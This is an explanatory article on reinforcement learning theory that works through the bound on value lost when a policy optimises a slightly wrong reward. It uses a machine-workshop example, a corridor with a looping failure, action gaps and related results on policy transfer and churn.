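# How much value is lost by optimising a slightly wrong reward: uniform-error bounds in Markov decision processes

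## Markov decision processes, rewards and the loss from a wrong reward

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decision-making under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker observes the state of a system and takes an action, which brings a numerical reward and moves the system, partly by chance, to a new state. Operations researchers have worked with MDPs since the 1950s, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act to collect reward, is based on them.

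The reward function defines the goal, since the best way of acting is by definition the one that collects the most reward over time. The true reward R defines what people want. The computer optimises an approximate reward R̂ ("R-hat"), which often differs from R because it comes from measurement, guesswork or a statistical fit. When R̂ is close to R, the best behaviour for R̂ may also be close to the best for R, depending on what "close" means.

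### States, actions and discounting

In the textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) define a Markov decision process (MDP) by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution for the starting state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

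Suppose a workshop has one machine, which is either sound or worn each morning. The owner can run a sound machine gently, which keeps it sound, or hard, which earns more but leaves it worn half the time. If the machine is worn, the owner can stop and repair it, which earns nothing and succeeds half the time, or run it as it is.

| State | Action | True reward R | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | run gently | 11 | sound |
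| sound | run hard | 18 | sound or worn, ½ each |
| worn | repair | 0 | sound or worn, ½ each |
| worn | run as it is | 5 | worn |

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may randomise and depend on the whole history, but the simplest kind fixes one action for each state. The workshop has four such policies.

Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. The workshop example uses γ = 0.9 throughout, so 10 units tomorrow count for 9 today. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of steps that count. It is 10 for the workshop and would be 100 at γ = 0.99. In the workshop, the first ten days carry about 65 per cent of the total weight, and it takes 44 days to pass 99 per cent. Jiang and Xie (2025) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that one can cut off an infinite run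 at a length of order 1/(1−γ) and lose little. Discounting can also represent random stopping instead of impatience. If the process stops after each step with probability 1−γ, the expected undiscounted sum of rewards equals the discounted sum, and the average run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps.

### Value and the Bellman equation

The value of a policy π from state s is its expected discounted reward:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

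The action-value Q^π(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first, regardless of what π prescribes, and follows π from the second step onward.

Nobody needs to add up the infinite series. Split off the first reward, and what remains is γ times the value from the next state. For a policy with one fixed action per state this gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

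V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′), with the sum over next states s′.

This is one linear equation per state, so ordinary algebra solves it (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025, *Discounted MDP*). Suppose the owner runs the machine gently when it is sound and repairs it when it is worn. Then V(sound) = 11 + 0.9 V(sound), which gives 110, and V(worn) = 0 + 0.9(½ × 110 + ½ V(worn)), which gives 90. If the owner runs the machine hard when it is sound but still repairs it when it is worn, V(sound) is 99 and V(worn) is 81.

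An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state at once. That one exists is not obvious, because the best policy for one starting point might have been a poor one for another. Agarwal and colleagues prove that it does exist in every MDP of this kind, and that it needs neither memory nor randomness. Its values, V⋆ and Q⋆, satisfy a second version of the Bellman equation, in which the best next action replaces the one that a given policy prescribes:

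Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q⋆(s′, a′), with the maximum over actions a′.

The maximum makes this equation non-linear, but a candidate solution is easy to check. The gentle policy has value 110 in the sound state and 90 in the worn state. Using these values, running a sound machine gently is worth 11 + 0.9 × 110 = 110, and running it hard is worth 18 + 0.9 × 100 = 108. Repairing a worn machine is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90, and running it is worth 5 + 0.9 × 90 = 86. The larger value in each state equals the gentle policy's value, so the equation holds and the policy is optimal. In the sound state, running gently beats running hard by only 2 units in 110.

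A greedy policy takes, in each state, the action that looks best under a given value function. If the function assigns a value to each state, the best-looking action is the one with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. A greedy policy is optimal if it uses V⋆ or Q⋆, but it can be poor if it uses a bad value function. For example, setting all future values to zero leaves only the immediate rewards, so the owner runs the machine hard when it is sound and never repairs it, and the value from the sound state drops to about 74.

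### Where a policy spends its time

Another way of computing value separates what a policy does from what the reward pays for it. The occupancy distribution of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends at each state-action pair:

d^π(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a), with the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. Under the hard-running policy, a machine that starts sound is certain to be run hard on the first day. A hard run and a repair each leave it sound with probability ½, so on every later day it is run hard with probability ½. Hard running therefore has occupancy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × ½ = 0.55, and repair has the remaining 0.45.

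Now write the value as a sum over time and over state-action pairs, and change the order of summation:

V^π = Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) R(s, a) = Σ_{s,a} R(s, a) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a) = (1/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a} d^π(s, a) R(s, a).

So value equals the expected reward under the occupancy distribution, divided by 1−γ. For the hard-running policy, the expected reward is 0.55 × 18 + 0.45 × 0 = 9.9, and dividing by 0.1 gives the 99 found above. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* give the same derivation line by line, including the step that moves the infinite sum outside the expectation, but they omit the factor 1−γ, so their occupancies add up to 1/(1−γ). Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019), in an earlier draft of *Reinforcement Learning*, instead multiply V and Q by this factor, which keeps all values between 0 and 1 when rewards are in that range. Anyone comparing bounds from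 different papers should check the convention first, because it can add or remove a factor of the effective horizon.

The occupancy of a fixed policy does not depend on the reward, so replacing R by R̂ changes that policy's value by the average of R̂ − R under its occupancy, times 1/(1−γ). Changing the reward can also change which policy is optimal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the set of all possible occupancies as a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, spanned by the occupancies of the deterministic policies. Each reward is a linear function on this solid, and an optimal policy lies at a corner where the function is highest. A slight change in the reward tilts the function slightly, and the highest point may stay where it is or jump to another corner.

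### Two measures of error in a reward

Suppose the owner has only estimates of R. The workshop's records come from a long period of mostly gentle running, and the last column gives the share of recorded days on which each pair occurs.

| State and action | R | R̂ | Absolute error | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound, run gently | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0.90 |
| sound, run hard | 18 | 22 | 4 | 0.04 |
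| worn, repair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| worn, run as it is | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.02 |

The uniform error ε, also called the sup-norm error, is the largest absolute difference between R and R̂ over all state-action pairs. Here it is 4, and the shares in the last column don't affect it.

The average error is the expected absolute or squared difference under a stated distribution of state-action pairs. Under the distribution in the records, the absolute version is 0.04 × 4 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.20 and the squared version is 0.72. If all four pairs had equal weight, the same table would give 1.5 and 5, so an average error is incomplete without its distribution.

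The average absolute error never exceeds ε, but ε can be arbitrarily large even when the average is small. This is because a state-action pair that never occurs in the data can have any error without changing the average. Jiang and Xie describe the same gap for value functions, where classical results require the largest error to be small, but fitting a function to data controls only an average error.

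Both measures are in the units of the reward, so "small" must mean small relative to the rewards at stake. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give an extreme case in *STARC*. Multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number ε, and separately by −ε, gives two rewards that can be arbitrarily close but rank all policies in opposite orders.

### Value loss

With R̂ in place of R, the Bellman equation gives the hard-running policy values of 121 from the sound state and 99 from the worn one. Deviating for one step lowers both values, since a gentle run from the sound state gives 11 + 0.9 × 121 = 119.9 and running a worn machine gives 7 + 0.9 × 99 = 96.1. An owner who optimises R̂ will therefore run the machine hard. But the workshop earns R, and under R this policy is worth 99 from the sound state, compared with 110 for gentle running.

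Value loss is that difference, the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy in use:

L(s) = V⋆(s) − V^π̂(s), with both values computed under R,

where π̂ is a policy that is optimal for R̂. It comes to 11 from the sound state and 9 from the worn one. R̂ enters only through the choice of π̂, and R does all the judging. The figure of 121 appears nowhere in the formula. It is what the owner expects to earn, and it exceeds the true 99 by 22, which is the average error under the policy's own occupancy, 0.55 × 4 = 2.2, divided by 0.1. An owner who set the expected 121 against the 110 from gentle running would see a gain of 11 where there is a loss of 11.

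Many authors call this quantity regret. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) uses the word in this sense, for the return lost under one reward by following a policy optimal for another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies it more widely, to any two policies compared under the same reward.

The loss of 11 units is also the sum of the discounted losses from individual hard runs. A single hard run followed by a return to the optimal policy loses 2 units, the difference between 110 and 108. The hard-running policy repeats this mistake every sound morning, and the discounted number of such mornings is 0.55 × 10 = 5.5, so the total loss is 5.5 × 2 = 11. Agarwal and colleagues prove the general form of this calculation, called the performance difference lemma. The effective horizon matters so much here because a policy that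 misjudges a state loses value each time it returns to that state.

Whether a small error in the reward guarantees a small value loss depends on how the error is measured. If the uniform error is ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ). In the workshop, this bound is 80 and the actual loss is 11. The average error is a less reliable guide. On the owner's records, R̂ is off by an average of only 0.20 a day, but the loss is 55 times that, because the records contain few hard runs and optimising R̂ leads to a policy with many.

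### Where the question arose

The question predates the practice of learning rewards from data. It arose in approximate dynamic programming, which computes policies from value functions too large to store exactly. Theorists had mostly assumed a table with one entry per state, but large problems required approximations. In 1994, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee asked whether small errors in such an approximation "could result in arbitrarily bad performance". They showed that they could not, slightly sharpening a result from Dimitri Bertsekas's 1987 textbook, and added a corollary for approximate rewards. Other work dealt with models estimated from samples. In 1998, Kearns and Singh studied a learner that must find a good policy from observed transitions without knowing the transition probabilities, so the errors lie in P. Rewards became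 a main source of error later, when researchers began to infer them from people's comparisons or demonstrations because, as Skalse and colleagues note, suitable rewards are so hard to write by hand for many tasks.

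## The bound for a uniformly accurate reward

Suppose R̂ differs from R by at most ε at every state-action pair, while the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. Then any policy π̂ that is optimal for R̂ has a value loss of at most 2ε/(1−γ), whatever the starting state:

V⋆(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2ε/(1−γ).

The proof takes two steps. It assumes nothing about the number of states or about how actions move the system between them.

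### The proof

Let V̂^π(s) stand for the value of a policy π when R̂ replaces R.

Take any policy and hold it fixed. Replacing R by R̂ then changes only what each step pays, by at most ε. The reward t steps from now has weight γ^t, and therefore

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ).

This bound cannot be improved. If a state always returns to itself and gives reward 1 under R and 1−ε under R̂, its values under the two rewards are 1/(1−γ) and (1−ε)/(1−γ), which differ by exactly ε/(1−γ). This is a special case of an example that Lobel and Parr constructed in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) for models with errors in both rewards and transitions. They tightened the classical bound for such models, but only in the part due to transition errors. With exact transitions, their formula also gives ε/(1−γ).

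Now compare two policies, π⋆, which is optimal for R, and π̂, which is optimal for R̂. Adding and subtracting their values under R̂ splits the loss into three differences:

V⋆ − V^π̂ = (V⋆ − V̂^π⋆) + (V̂^π⋆ − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The middle difference compares the two policies under R̂ and cannot be positive, because no policy does better than π̂ under that reward. Each outer difference compares one policy's values under the two rewards, so it is at most ε/(1−γ), and the total is at most 2ε/(1−γ). Lobel and Parr give this argument and note that similar results are common in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour.

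The factor 2 appears because R̂ can underestimate the best policy's reward by ε at every step while overestimating the chosen policy's reward by ε at every step. A policy that earns almost 2ε less per step than the best one can then score slightly higher under R̂. Singh and Yee interpret their bound for greedy policies in the same way, as an expected loss at each step of about twice the approximation error.

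From the sound state, the workshop's R̂ values the gentle policy correctly but overrates the hard-running policy by 22, which puts the hard-running policy 11 ahead of the gentle one. The three differences are 0, −11 and 22, which add up to the loss of 11. The bound of 80 allows them to be as large as 40, 0 and 40. The first 40 covers the possibility that R̂ underrates the best policy, but no entry of R̂ is too low. An owner who knew this could drop that 40 and use a bound of 40.

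The argument still works if the planner can choose only from a limited set of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent. Then π⋆ is the best policy in the set, and the loss is relative to that policy rather than to the best policy of all.

### A case that reaches the bound

Consider an MDP with one state and two actions. The true reward is +ε for the good action and −ε for the bad one, but R̂ is 0 for both, so the uniform error is ε. All policies tie under R̂, so a planner may choose the bad action forever. Its return is then −ε/(1−γ) instead of ε/(1−γ), a loss of exactly 2ε/(1−γ). With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is −10 instead of 10.

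The example also works without a tie. Suppose R̂ assigns the bad action a small reward δ > 0, so that always taking it is the only optimal policy. The loss is still 2ε/(1−γ), the uniform error is now ε + δ, and the bound is 2(ε + δ)/(1−γ). As δ shrinks to zero, the loss approaches the bound, so no constant below 2 would be correct for every MDP. Equality does require a tie, because the middle difference must be zero, which makes π⋆ optimal for R̂ as well. Choosing between the two actions by a coin toss at every step would halve the loss, so a planner that randomises can sometimes lose less than the bound.

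For the loss to be this large, R̂ must be wrong by the full ε at every step of both policies, with opposite signs. This is impossible if the two policies have state-action pairs in common, because an error at a shared pair moves both values in the same direction. The occupancy formula makes this precise. Leaving out the middle difference, which is never positive, gives

V⋆ − V^π̂ ≤ (1/(1−γ)) Σ (d^π⋆(s, a) − d^π̂(s, a)) (R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)),

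with the sum over all state-action pairs. If the two policies have 90 per cent of their occupancy in common, the right-hand side is at most a tenth of 2ε/(1−γ). In the workshop this does not help, since from the sound state the gentle policy and the hard-running policy have no state-action pair in common.

### Imperfect planners and reused policies

In large problems, planners rarely find an exactly optimal policy for R̂. Suppose the planner's policy has a value under R̂ that is within η of the best. The middle difference can then be as large as η, and the bound becomes

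2ε/(1−γ) + η.

The bound adds η without multiplying it by the effective horizon, because η is already a shortfall in total discounted value. If the workshop's owner stops planning with a policy whose value under R̂ is within 1 unit of the best, the bound rises from 80 to 81. If the planner instead consults an approximate value function at every step, Singh and Yee's corollary on approximate payoffs adds the errors in that function to the reward errors and multiplies the sum by the effective horizon.

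The theorem also applies to transfer learning, where an agent reuses what it learned on old tasks for a new one, and the rewards can differ without either being mistaken. If only the reward has changed, the old reward is R̂ and the new one is R. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods vary. They write the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, so that new prices mean new weights, and bound the loss by a multiple of the distance between the old and new weights. This distance also limits the uniform error, because the two rewards differ at any state-action pair by at most the distance times the length of the feature vector.

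Two years later, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, removed the assumption that the new reward is a combination of the features. Their agent has a library of policies, each optimal for some old reward R_j. It estimates their action-values under a reference reward R_i and always takes the action with the highest estimate across the library. Writing ‖·‖ for the largest absolute difference, and e for the largest error in the estimates, they prove that the loss under the new reward R is at most

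(2/(1−γ)) × (‖R − R_i‖ + min_j ‖R_i − R_j‖ + e).

If the library contains an optimal policy for R_i and the estimates are exact, the last two terms vanish and the bound reduces to the theorem above with R̂ = R_i.

### Other horizons and objectives

The only fact about discounting that the proof uses is that the weights on the rewards sum to 1/(1−γ). For an objective whose weights sum to W, the same two steps show that a fixed policy's value changes by at most Wε and the loss is at most 2Wε.

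| Objective | Total weight W | Loss at most | Example with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| discounted sum | 1/(1−γ) | 2ε/(1−γ) | 2 for γ = 0.9 |
| undiscounted sum over H steps | H | 2Hε | 20 for H = 100 |
| long-run average per step | 1 | 2ε | 0.2 per step |
| one scored decision | 1 | 2ε | 0.2 |

The one-state example reaches the bound in every row. The average-reward row has no horizon factor only because its loss is per step, and a loss of 0.2 per step still adds up to 20 over a hundred steps. Some textbooks multiply discounted values by 1−γ, which gives a bound of 2ε for the same reason.

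For average reward, *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) covers models in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities may be off by ε. The best achievable average then changes by at most ε(D + 1), where D is the diameter of the MDP, the expected time to travel between the two states farthest apart. Reward errors contribute ε to this bound and transition errors contribute εD. Reward errors are therefore less harmful here, since their effect on the average does not grow with the size of the system.

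A single scored decision is the case γ = 0, where only the first reward counts. This case also describes longer tasks in which a judge gives one score to a whole run. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, study a method that uses linear regression to recover the reward of each state from an expert's scores of complete trajectories. They prove that the loss is at most twice the sum of the largest error in the expert's scores and the largest misfit of the regression. If the expert rounds to whole stars, each score is off by at most half a star, so the loss is at most one star when the regression fits the rounded scores perfectly.

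The bound has no horizon factor because the score already covers the whole run. The errors are correspondingly larger, since at γ = 0.9 an error of 1 at every step adds up to an error of 10 in the total. The result also requires the discounted feature totals of both the truly optimal policy and the chosen one to be weighted averages of the totals in the scored trajectories. If a policy's totals fall outside that range, its error can be larger by a factor that depends on how far outside they lie.

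Burchfiel and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated navigation task built from a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares. With 30 random trajectories and only five possible scores, the policies achieved on average more than 0.8 of the best possible value. This is encouraging for the use of coarse scores, but it doesn't test the theorem, because random trajectories may not meet the theorem's condition.

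The bound also holds for some objectives that are not expected values. A cautious planner might maximise the entropic utility, (1/β) log E[exp(βG)], where G is the discounted total reward of a run and a negative β penalises variation between runs. Replacing R by R̂ changes G by at most ε/(1−γ) in every run, not just on average. Adding a constant to G in every run adds the same constant to the utility, and raising G in some runs never lowers the utility. A fixed policy's utility therefore changes by at most ε/(1−γ), and comparing the two policies as before gives the same bound. *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features* (2021) proves a version for transfer with the same factor of 2/(1−γ), apart from a scale factor that accounts for the discounting.

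### When the loss is exactly zero

With finitely many actions, a sufficiently small error in the reward usually does not change the best policy. How small it must be depends on the action gap, which is the difference in Q⋆ between the best action in a state and the next-best, not counting ties for best. If the gap exceeds 2ε/(1−γ) in every state, the loss is zero.

Suppose that π̂ took a suboptimal action in some state s. Even if it acted optimally from the next step onward, it would lose at least the action gap at s, so its loss from s would exceed 2ε/(1−γ). This contradicts the theorem, so every action that π̂ takes is optimal for R.

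In the workshop, the gap is 2 in the sound state (110 against 108) and 4 in the worn state (90 against 86). Since 2ε/(1−γ) is 20ε here, any reward estimate with a uniform error below 0.1 leads to an optimal policy.

The action-gap condition is sufficient but not necessary. Among the four policies that fix one action per state, the only possible losses from the sound state are 0, 11 and about 36. If 20ε is less than 11, the loss from that state must be 0, so any error below 0.55 is harmless there. This limit is exact, because if R̂ underrates gentle running by slightly more than 0.55 and overrates hard running and repair by the same amount, the owner switches to running the machine hard. The action-gap condition is more than five times stricter because it counts only the loss from a single mistake, whereas a policy that fixes one action per state repeats the mistake whenever it returns to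 that state.

The owner does not know the true gaps, because they depend on R, but the argument also holds with R and R̂ swapped. If R̂ has a single best action in each state, and its gaps under R̂ all exceed 2ε/(1−γ), then π̂ is also optimal for R. A planner that knows ε can check this condition without knowing R. With the owner's estimates, the gaps under R̂ are 1.1 and 2.9 and the threshold is 80, so the check correctly fails.

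When only some states have large gaps, the same reasoning can still rule out some actions. The fixed-policy step, applied to action-values, shows that Q⋆ and its counterpart under R̂ differ by at most ε/(1−γ) at every state-action pair. Under R̂, the value of the truly best action is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ) below that of the apparent best, and a planner can discard any action that falls further below. *How Does an Approximate Model Help in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) uses this argument for a learner with an approximate model of the transitions. The learner then has to search only among the remaining actions.

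Large gaps are rare in control problems with short time steps. If a controller acts ten times as often, each action matters about a tenth as much, so the gaps shrink about tenfold. The threshold stays roughly the same, because the reward error per step falls tenfold while the effective horizon grows tenfold. With a continuous range of actions, there is typically no second-best action, so the condition cannot hold.

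### Measurements in the Four-Rooms gridworld

*The Laplacian Keyboard* (Chandrasekar and Machado, 2026) compares a bound of this kind with measured errors. Chandrasekar and Machado wanted an agent that could explore an environment without any reward and later handle whatever reward it received, by approximating that reward as a combination of a few basis functions. The approximation is R̂ here.

The basis functions are eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian I − P, where P contains the probabilities of moving between states under a fixed policy (made symmetric if necessary). The first eigenvectors vary smoothly between neighbouring states, and later ones oscillate more and more rapidly. Fitting the reward R to the first k eigenvectors by least squares gives R̂, which smooths out sharp local features of R.

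The theorem requires a bound on the uniform error ε, the largest absolute difference between R and R̂ in any state. Let ‖R‖_G measure how sharply the reward changes between neighbouring states, and let λ be the first eigenvalue left out. The sum over all states of the squared difference between R and R̂ is at most ‖R‖_G²/λ. Since ε cannot exceed the square root of this sum, ε ≤ ‖R‖_G/√λ.

They then compare the optimal value under R with the optimal value under R̂, written V̂⋆. Let Δ be the largest difference between the two over all states. The Bellman equations for V⋆ and V̂⋆ differ by at most ε in the immediate reward and by at most γΔ in the value of what follows, so Δ ≤ ε + γΔ. Rearranging gives

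Δ ≤ ε/(1−γ) ≤ ‖R‖_G / ((1−γ)√λ).

The formula has no factor of 2 because Δ compares the best values under two different rewards, rather than measuring the value lost by using R̂. In the one-state example, V⋆ is ε/(1−γ) and V̂⋆ is 0, so Δ is half the loss of 2ε/(1−γ). A bound on the loss must therefore be twice the formula.

Chandrasekar and Machado ran the test in Four-Rooms, a standard gridworld, using a version with 104 states. They chose four reward functions of increasing complexity. In each, the reward depended only on the state that the agent entered, and the episode ended at certain marked states. They computed the eigenvectors for an agent that moved at random and reconstructed each reward with different numbers of eigenvectors. They found the optimal values by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, and plotted the measured value error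 beside two bounds, ε/(1−γ) and the version based on smoothness.

The measured error stayed below the bound in every case, and the gap between the two shrank as k grew. Smooth rewards had much smaller errors than irregular ones. The paper plots the comparison as curves and does not quantify how loose the bound was.

Since the bound is a theorem, the measurements could not have exceeded it and could only show how much slack it leaves. Some of the narrowing was also inevitable, because with all 104 eigenvectors the reconstruction is exact, so the error and ε/(1−γ) both reach zero. The smoothness version is looser, as the authors acknowledge, partly because it replaces the largest error in any state with the root of the summed squares, which is about ten times as large when the error is spread evenly over 104 states.

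In a separate example in the same gridworld, with k = 5, the optimal policy for the reconstructed reward never reaches the goal, although the optimal policy for the original reward does. Least squares minimises the total squared error for the five eigenvectors, but it does not control the largest error. The authors point out that a reward localised in a small part of the state space needs many eigenvectors. With too few, R̂ can be nearly right across most of the grid but badly wrong at the goal.

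## What a small value loss does and does not promise

A policy that never reaches its goal, like the one in Four-Rooms, can still satisfy the bound of 2ε/(1−γ). This is because a value loss can be small relative to the range of possible values and still equal all the value an optimal policy would obtain from the task.

### The loss as a share of the range

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so that a policy's value lies between 0 (no reward at any step) and 100 (a reward of 1 at every step). If R̂ has a uniform error of 0.01, the loss is at most 2, or 2 per cent of this range.

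The bound on the loss, as a percentage of the range of possible values, does not depend on the horizon. At γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 0.2 out of 10, and at γ = 0.999 it is at most 20 out of 1,000, which is 2% in both cases. The bound and the range both contain the factor 1/(1−γ), so it cancels. For rewards in an interval of length B, the loss is at most 2ε/B of the range.

A small value loss is a strong guarantee for a task that gives reward steadily. If the reward is the fraction of each hour's output that a factory can sell, a loss of 2 out of a possible 100 means the discounted average of this fraction is 2 percentage points below the best achievable. In many tasks, however, rewards are rare, and even the best policy achieves only a small fraction of the possible value.

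### A corridor and a loop

An agent stands at the start of a corridor. It can stay there or start walking, but after that it must keep walking. After 50 steps it reaches a goal, where it receives a single reward of 1. All other true rewards are 0. With γ = 0.99, starting immediately is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605.

Suppose R̂ is correct except that it gives a reward of 0.01 for each step the agent stays at the start. Under R̂, staying there forever is worth 0.01/(1−0.99) = 1.0, which is more than 0.605. The optimal policy for R̂ therefore stays at the start forever and gets a true return of 0. Its loss is 0.605, less than a third of the upper bound of 2.

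An error of ε in the loop makes looping appear to be worth 100ε, which exceeds 0.605 once ε is above about 0.006. The agent then loses all the value there was to gain, whereas with a smaller error it sets off at once and loses nothing.

The bound can rule out this failure only when the error is smaller. A policy with one fixed action per state earns either 0.605 or 0 here, so if its loss is guaranteed to be below 0.605, the agent must reach the goal. The bound falls below 0.605 when ε is below about 0.003, which is half the true limit because of the factor 2 in the bound.

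The error that the agent can tolerate shrinks quickly as the goal moves away:

| Steps to the goal | True value of setting off | Error at which the agent starts to loop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.0061 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.0037 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.0013 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.000066 |

Singh and Yee similarly warned, alongside their own bound, that "small losses" in discounted payoff need not mean "near success" at a task. In their example, the only objective is to reach a goal state, and with a small discount factor, a policy that gets there has little more value than one that never does. At γ = 0.9, a policy that never reaches a goal 50 steps away loses only 0.005 out of a value range of 10.

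They advised choosing the rewards and the discount factor carefully, so that small numerical errors do not stop an agent from learning a policy that meets the important criteria. In the corridor, changing the discount factor alone does not help much. The agent starts to loop when the error reaches (1−γ)γ⁵⁰, which is at most 0.0073 for any γ, because a higher γ increases the value of looping as well as the value of the goal.

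Changing the rewards helps far more. Suppose each step before the goal gives a reward of −1 and later steps give 0. Looping forever then has a discounted return of −100, and walking to the goal has a return of −39.5, so the agent prefers the loop only if R̂ overstates its reward by more than 0.605 per step. The rewards still span one unit, but the tolerable error is a hundred times larger.

Real reward functions also produce loops. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a common loophole in which an agent moves in circles to collect a reward for progress repeatedly and never reaches its destination.

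### Loss relative to what is attainable

A natural remedy is to divide the loss by the difference between the best and worst values that any policy can achieve, as Skalse and colleagues do. In the corridor, the attainable values run from 0 to 0.605, so the looping policy loses 100 per cent of the attainable range, compared with 0.6 per cent of the range from 0 to 100.

The choice of scale also matters in the workshop. With rewards from 0 to 18, values could run from 0 to 180, and the owner's loss of 11 is 6 per cent of that range. But the values attainable from the sound state run only from about 74 to 110. The loss is 30 per cent of this narrower range, and the bound of 80 is more than twice its width, so the bound gives the owner no information.

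A loss that is small relative to the size of the reward function can still be large relative to the attainable range, because a reward function can have large entries even when all policies earn nearly the same total. Skalse and colleagues studied EPIC, the distance between rewards proposed in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, and proved that a small EPIC distance limits the loss in proportion to the size of the reward function but not in proportion to the attainable range.

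The attainable range is also flawed because it depends on the worst policy, however absurd that policy is. If we add a pit beside the start of the corridor, where an agent that jumps in gets −1 at every step for ever, the worst value becomes −100. The loss from looping then falls to 0.6 per cent of the attainable range, although the agent fails exactly as before.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use two baselines that avoid this problem. One is the best expected reward of a policy chosen without information about the environment or what the designer wants. The other is what an agent achieves by expertly optimising a reward function unrelated to the true one. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between the two. Their rewards lie between −1 and 1, but in the cases they have in mind the lower baseline is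 close to 0, so catastrophic performance can be in the middle of the range.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility keeps the grid it already has, and even random actions are unlikely to do serious harm, because that takes competence. The same is true of the corridor on a small scale. An agent that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to set off earns 0.599 on average, almost as much as the best policy, while the agent that optimises R̂ perfectly earns 0.

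### Close values, close policies and close outcomes

A small uniform error between two rewards guarantees only that they give close values, not that they give similar policies or that those policies have similar outcomes.

Suppose a hard run in the workshop truly paid 20 instead of 18. Running a sound machine hard would then be worth 20 + 0.9 × 100 = 110, the same as running it gently. At 19.99 the owner should always run the machine gently, and at 20.01 always hard. Moving from 19.99 to 20.01 raises the best value from the sound state by only 0.055, but the owner, who never had a worn machine under gentle running, now finds one on half of all mornings from the second day on.

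Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that an arbitrarily small change in reward can change the optimal policy wherever finitely many best actions tie. If each state has a single best action, both for the current reward and for all nearby rewards, the optimal policy changes continuously with the reward. If two best actions tie in some state, any rule that picks one of them is discontinuous at that reward. The proof adds a tiny amount δ to the action-value of the tied action that the rule didn't pick, then solves the Bellman equation backwards for a reward that produces the new values. That reward differs from the old one by at most (1+γ)δ, but its optimal policy takes the other action.

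Randomising evenly over the tied actions does not remove the jump. If m actions tie, each has probability 1/m, and the slightest change in the reward can give one of them probability 1. This moves (m−1)/m of the probability, which is at least half. Clearly inferior actions still get probability 0, for the reason given with the action-gap condition.

None of this contradicts the bound. If the tie is in R, both policies are optimal, so jumping from one to the other loses no true value. The jump matters only if the policies differ in some way that R leaves out, such as the danger that a worn machine poses to its operator. In the corridor, the tie occurs under R̂, at an error of about 0.006, and the jump reduces true value by 0.605, which is within the bound.

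Policies can change a great deal in practice while performance stays the same. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that learn to play Atari video games by estimating action-values with a neural network. In a typical run, a single learning update changed the greedy action in about 10 per cent of states. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, each update still changed it in about 5 per cent of states. More than 50 specialists had guessed how many updates a 10 per cent change would take, and their median guess was 1,000.

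These changes came from updates to the value estimates while the reward stayed fixed, but small action gaps seem to matter here too. Churn fell substantially when Schaul and colleagues used a learning method that widens the gaps. Pokou (2026) proves a state-by-state version of the action-gap condition in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*. If a shop reorders whenever its stock falls below some level, the gap is typically small only near that level, so a small error in the action-values moves the reorder point only slightly.

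But the number of states where two policies choose different actions is a poor guide to how much their outcomes differ. The two policies in the corridor differ only in the start state, yet only one of them ever reaches the goal. Small differences can also build up over time. If two policies choose different actions with probability 0.01 at each step, there is a 63 per cent chance that they will do so at least once within 100 steps.

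A designer can make the optimal policy itself continuous in the reward by using entropy regularisation. This encourages randomness by adding α times the entropy of the action probabilities to the reward at each step. The optimal policy then spreads its probability over the actions, giving more to those with higher values. Xu shows that if two rewards differ by at most ε, the share of probability that moves from some actions to others between their optimal policies is at most ε/(2α(1−γ)) in any state.

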